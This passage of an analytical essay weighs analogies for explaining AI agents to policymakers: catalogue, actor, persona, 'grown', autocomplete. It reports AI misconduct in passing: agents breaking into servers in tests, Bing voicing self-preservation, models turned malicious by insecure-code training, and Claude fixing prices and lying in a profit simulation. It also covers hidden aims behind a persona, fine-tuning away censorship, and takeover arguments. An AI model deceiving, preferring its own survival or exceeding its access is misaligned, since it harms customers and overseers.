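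However, a catalogue does nothing until somebody consults it. Farrell and colleagues accept that future AI systems may be more like agents, but hold that language models are not such systems, "any more than were library card catalogs". In Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi adds that models lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one. In his view, prompting a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent.

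That may be true of a model that only produces text. But people say that a thermostat has a goal because it measures the temperature and moves it toward a setting. A coding agent that runs tests, receives the error messages and edits its program until the tests pass does something similar. The catalogue comparison therefore suits questions about ownership, bias and misinformation, but it gives an official no reason to expect that a system might break into another company's servers, as agents did during tests in 2026.

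### An actor playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that people can use everyday words such as "believes" and "deceives" without attributing beliefs or intentions to a neural network. The developer's hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such an assistant would. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. On this view, the model was playing a character who fears death, and its training text contains many such characters.

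Shanahan and colleagues think an improviser is a better comparison than an actor with a script, and they use the game of twenty questions to explain why. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not have picked anything. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. The researchers therefore also describe the model as a simulator that keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on.

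This gives us a practical way to tell three kinds of false answer apart. If a model is making something up, its answers will vary widely when a user asks again, as DeepSeek-V3's did about Adam Kalai's birthday. If it is playing an honest person with outdated information, it will keep giving the same wrong answer. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup would name France as champion each time. If it is playing a liar, its answers will depend on what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An investigator could expose the lie by posing as each buyer in turn.

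Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models that had only been pretrained, and said it was unclear how far the comparison would hold after further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, extend it to current chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant.

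Marks and colleagues take their best evidence from an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. The models then generated text expressing a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what kind of person would write each reply. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is only being helpful. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

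Marks and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the Assistant in human terms is useful, even if it is a mistake to reason that way about the network. Bender and Inie would object, but the approach predicted something a purely mechanical description did not. Marks and colleagues admit that the evidence from inside models may be skewed in their favour, because researchers may find it easier to interpret what a model keeps from pretraining than what it first learns in post-training.

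A model also brings its own habits to a role. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters from books and scripts, and compared each character's choices with the same model's default choices without the character. At about three quarters of 3,846 decision points, the character would have accepted the model's default. Where they differed, the model was more cautious. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that four role-play characters kept much of the activity associated with the Assistant. People who take "actor" to mean a performer who can become anybody will therefore expect too much change between roles.

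Comparing a model to an actor can also lead people to underestimate what the model can do. An actor playing a surgeon can't perform surgery, but a model playing a programmer can write working programs. Lin avoids this problem by calling models simulators "of discourse and task performance", although a listener may still think of a flight simulator, which doesn't fly.

The greatest danger is that "it was only playing a role" makes a harmful act sound like pretence. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warn that this explanation would be little comfort to someone whom an agent had tricked into sending real money to a real bank account. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Outside a simulation, customers would have paid the fixed prices whatever character the model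 was playing.

The comparison also doesn't settle whether training a well-behaved character is enough to control a system. Marks and colleagues contrast two views. The network may have aims of its own and wear the Assistant as a mask, or it may be a neutral engine that runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program. Shanahan and colleagues favoured something like the second view in 2023, writing that "it is role-play all the way down". Marks and colleagues say they do not know how completely the character explains what a model does. If the network does have aims of its own, a regulator who checks only how the character behaves will miss them.

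### Something grown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares prefer to say that people grow AI systems. In *Resources for Chapter 2*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AIs are code running on computers but differ from handcrafted software, and that many assumptions about human inventions don't apply to AIs.

The comparison with plant breeding corrects the impression, which "machine" and "database" both encourage, that engineers decide what each part of a network does. A tomato breeder chooses which plants to cross without deciding what each gene will do, and engineers choose a network's design and training data but not its weights. A law that requires a company to explain why its system rejected someone's application has to allow for this, because there may be no written rule to cite.

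In some ways developers have more control than a gardener, since they can copy a network exactly or go back to an earlier version. Calling a network "grown" may also make developers sound less responsible than they are, because a gardener can't be blamed for the weather, but a company chooses what to train on and what to reward.

"Grown" also suggests that a network is alive and has a drive to survive. Plants grow towards light because ancestors that did so left more offspring. A network has no such ancestry, though training might still give it tendencies with similar effects. Researchers have to test each system separately for those tendencies.

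Yudkowsky and Soares conclude much more than the comparison of neural networks to something "grown" can support. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it. A review in Lawfare counters that this depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned system could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* objects that the book greatly underestimates how easily people will stay in control. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The word "grown" describes well how networks come about, but their complaint is fair if someone uses it as proof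 of danger.

### Four distinctions

Lin offers a way to check any comparison by listing four distinctions that people tend to blur when they talk about language models. He applies them to the AI policies of academic publishers.

Lin first distinguishes the pretrained model from the product that people use. In a 2024 trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher at diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, yet doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to how the doctors and the AI worked together. So when a legislator asks how good the model is at diagnosis, the answer depends on how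 it is used.

The same distinction matters for control. The Chinese company DeepSeek's app has filters that interrupt answers on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Removing those filters would not remove all the censorship, because post-training put some of it into the weights of the R1 model. Independent groups reduced that censorship by training the published weights further, which got the model to answer many of the questions it had refused.

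Next, Lin separates everything a model could produce from the answers someone sees. People who call a model "the average of the internet" have often seen bland answers that result from cautious prompts and settings. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images for an exhibition and showed about 20. An official who tries a chatbot once has seen only one of many possible answers and should vary the question before judging what the system can do.

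The third distinction is between kinds of memory: a model's weights, the text of the current conversation, and records that the product keeps elsewhere. The American Psychological Association tells authors that the organisation running an AI system will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that this treats every system alike, when the risk depends on where each system stores the text, how long it is kept, and who can reuse it. For example, a reviewer who runs a model on her own computer doesn't have to send a confidential manuscript to any company. But the warning does apply to many ordinary chatbots, and an author who follows it will at worst be too careful.

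SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science also warn that models may have incomplete knowledge because their training data stops at a certain date. Lin replies that a product with web search can find newer material. He wants editors to ask whether the system searched and how someone verified its main claims.

Finally, Lin separates competence at a task from agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions. The same two publishers state that AI cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. An editor can't learn from that statement whether a model can find a statistical error in a manuscript, and needs results from tests on manuscripts with known errors. In Lin's legal example, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal didn't need a theory of whether chatbots understand anything to hold an airline liable for false information from its chatbot and to reject the suggestion that the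 chatbot was separately responsible.

These distinctions are useful for exposing vague claims, but Lin has not shown that vague wording in the policies did any damage. He chose the passages to illustrate his argument. He also cites an analysis that found no detectable difference in how much AI-assisted writing was published by journals with AI policies, about 70% of the total, and journals without them. If authors pay so little attention to the rules, rewriting the accompanying explanations may change nothing.

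### Changing the words

*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) proposes replacing human-like wording with terms for what people use a system to do. Bender and Inie make a person the subject of the sentence whenever possible.

| Usual wording | Their replacement |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Automatic transcription |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |
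| Chatbot | Conversation simulator |
| Goal | Success condition |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

*A selection of the substitutions that Bender and Inie suggest.*

They admit that some of the replacements are clunky and longer than the originals, but say that making people stop and think is no bad thing. Other replacements have hardly any drawbacks. "Automatic transcription" is as short as "speech recognition" and easier to understand, and "the students used ChatGPT" makes it clear who did the work.

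"Undesirable output" is less clear than "hallucination", the word it replaces, because it covers insults and rambling answers as well as falsehoods. A writer who dislikes "hallucination" can say "false statement" or "made-up reference", which are more exact and do not imply that software perceives anything.

The replacement for "AI agent" has sixteen syllables instead of four. Bender and Inie like it partly for its unpleasant acronym, and they invite better ideas. The term could do harm in a law, because a company that had tested its agent might argue that the agent was no longer "unverified" and that the law did not apply. "A program that uses a language model to operate other software" is even longer, but it describes what a legislator should look for. Bender and Inie also call language models machines for "extruding" text, which is itself an analogy. It suggests dough squeezed through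 a die, and it leaves out that a language model can produce different text after its output fails a test.

Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that precise substitutes often make prose clumsy. Substitutes can also leave out information that readers need. For example, "The output contained inaccuracies" would poorly describe what Claude did in the business simulation, because it omits that the false statements served its instruction to maximise profit. A writer can include that fact without using the verb "lied" or claiming anything about what the model felt or intended. Experiments have found that human-like wording in articles has little immediate effect, so a substitution that makes a sentence harder to understand is probably not worth making.

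### Several analogies at once

A speaker could also keep a flawed analogy and add another to correct it. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) developed this method in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* after interviewing medical students. Many students had learned about blood flow by comparing it with household plumbing, which explains well why a narrow vessel resists the flow. Unlike pipes, however, vessels stretch, and the heart pumps in beats. The students knew that vessels stretch, but they tended to think stretching mattered only because it changed a vessel's width, the one thing that matters in a rigid pipe.

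Spiro and colleagues report that students made such mistakes even when teachers and textbooks had stressed an analogy's limits. Over time, the students forgot the warning but remembered the analogy. If legislators do the same, adding "this is only an analogy" to a briefing will do little good.

Their main example of the remedy is muscle. A muscle fibre contracts because tiny arms inside it repeatedly grip a neighbouring strand and pull. Teachers compare the arms to the oars of a rowing crew, which conveys their shape well but wrongly suggests that they all pull in time and slip through water instead of gripping something. A turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together, shows how the parts move towards the middle without getting shorter themselves. Finger cuffs, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls on it, show why a fibre can stretch only so far. Students keep all these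 analogies and use each one only for the aspect it represents accurately.

The evidence for this method is thin. In 1988 Spiro and colleagues had only informal signs that it worked and had not completed a formal test. They found the mistakes they describe in open-ended interviews, many of which were about other matters. They had no comparison group that had learned without analogies, so some students might have made the same mistakes anyway.

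In *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, Donnelly and McDaniel compared literal explanations with analogies in four experiments. People answered questions about basic details better after a literal explanation, and questions that required inference better after an analogy. These results are a reason to include both in a briefing, but they do not show whether two analogies are better than one.

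Gray and Holyoak (2021) add that to learn from an analogy, people first have to understand why the familiar thing behaves as it does. A class can learn about cells from a restaurant kitchen, with cooks as the structures that make proteins, because students already know what cooks do. Many people who use autocomplete every day could not say how it chooses a word, so they may conclude from the comparison only that the system is unimpressive.

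A speaker might explain an AI agent with a set of analogies, starting with autocomplete to show how it produces text. An aircraft's autopilot would then show how the results of a calculation can move things without a person approving each step. But engineers wrote the autopilot's rules, so the speaker would add the tomato breeder to explain why nobody wrote the agent's. This takes several minutes, and a listener who remembers only autocomplete would miss the other two points. Nobody seems to have tested such a set on legislators.

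### "It is autocomplete", checked and rewritten

Suppose a government agency plans to let an AI agent answer letters and make payments. A legislator asks what the agent is, and an adviser replies, "It is autocomplete." To check this analogy, the adviser can list what people know about autocomplete on a phone and see whether each item is also true of the agent.

| Autocomplete on a phone | The agency's agent |
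|---|---|
| Adds a little text at a time, based on the text so far | The same |
| Learned from what people have written | Partly the same, but later training also rewarded good results |
| Sometimes suggests something false | The same |
| Makes mistakes that the user notices at once | Often makes mistakes that look right |
| Suggests only familiar phrases | Can work out answers that nobody has written down |
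| Does nothing until the user accepts a suggestion | Acts at once, unless the agency requires approval |
| Can at worst spoil a message | Can pay the wrong person |
| Stops when the user turns it off | Stops only if somebody has the means and authority to stop it |

The comparison holds for how the agent produces text. It fails mostly where the answer depends on what the agency has connected the model to and who supervises it, which are also the things a legislator can do something about. A better reply would keep the part that holds and state the rest literally:

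"This agent writes a word or part of a word at a time, as autocomplete does, but other software runs some of what it writes as commands. It can send letters and pay money before anyone has read its work, and its mistakes may look convincing. Questions to ask before approving it include which accounts it can use, which actions need a person's approval and who can stop it."

That replaces three words with more than sixty. If the adviser has time for only one sentence, a twelve-word version is "It writes like autocomplete, but other software acts on what it writes". Bender and Inie would presumably prefer "produces text" to "writes", and the sentence would work equally well with that change.

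The legislator can't learn from either version how often the agent gets things wrong. To find out, the agency could run the agent on last year's letters with the payments switched off and count how many people it would have paid the wrong amount.
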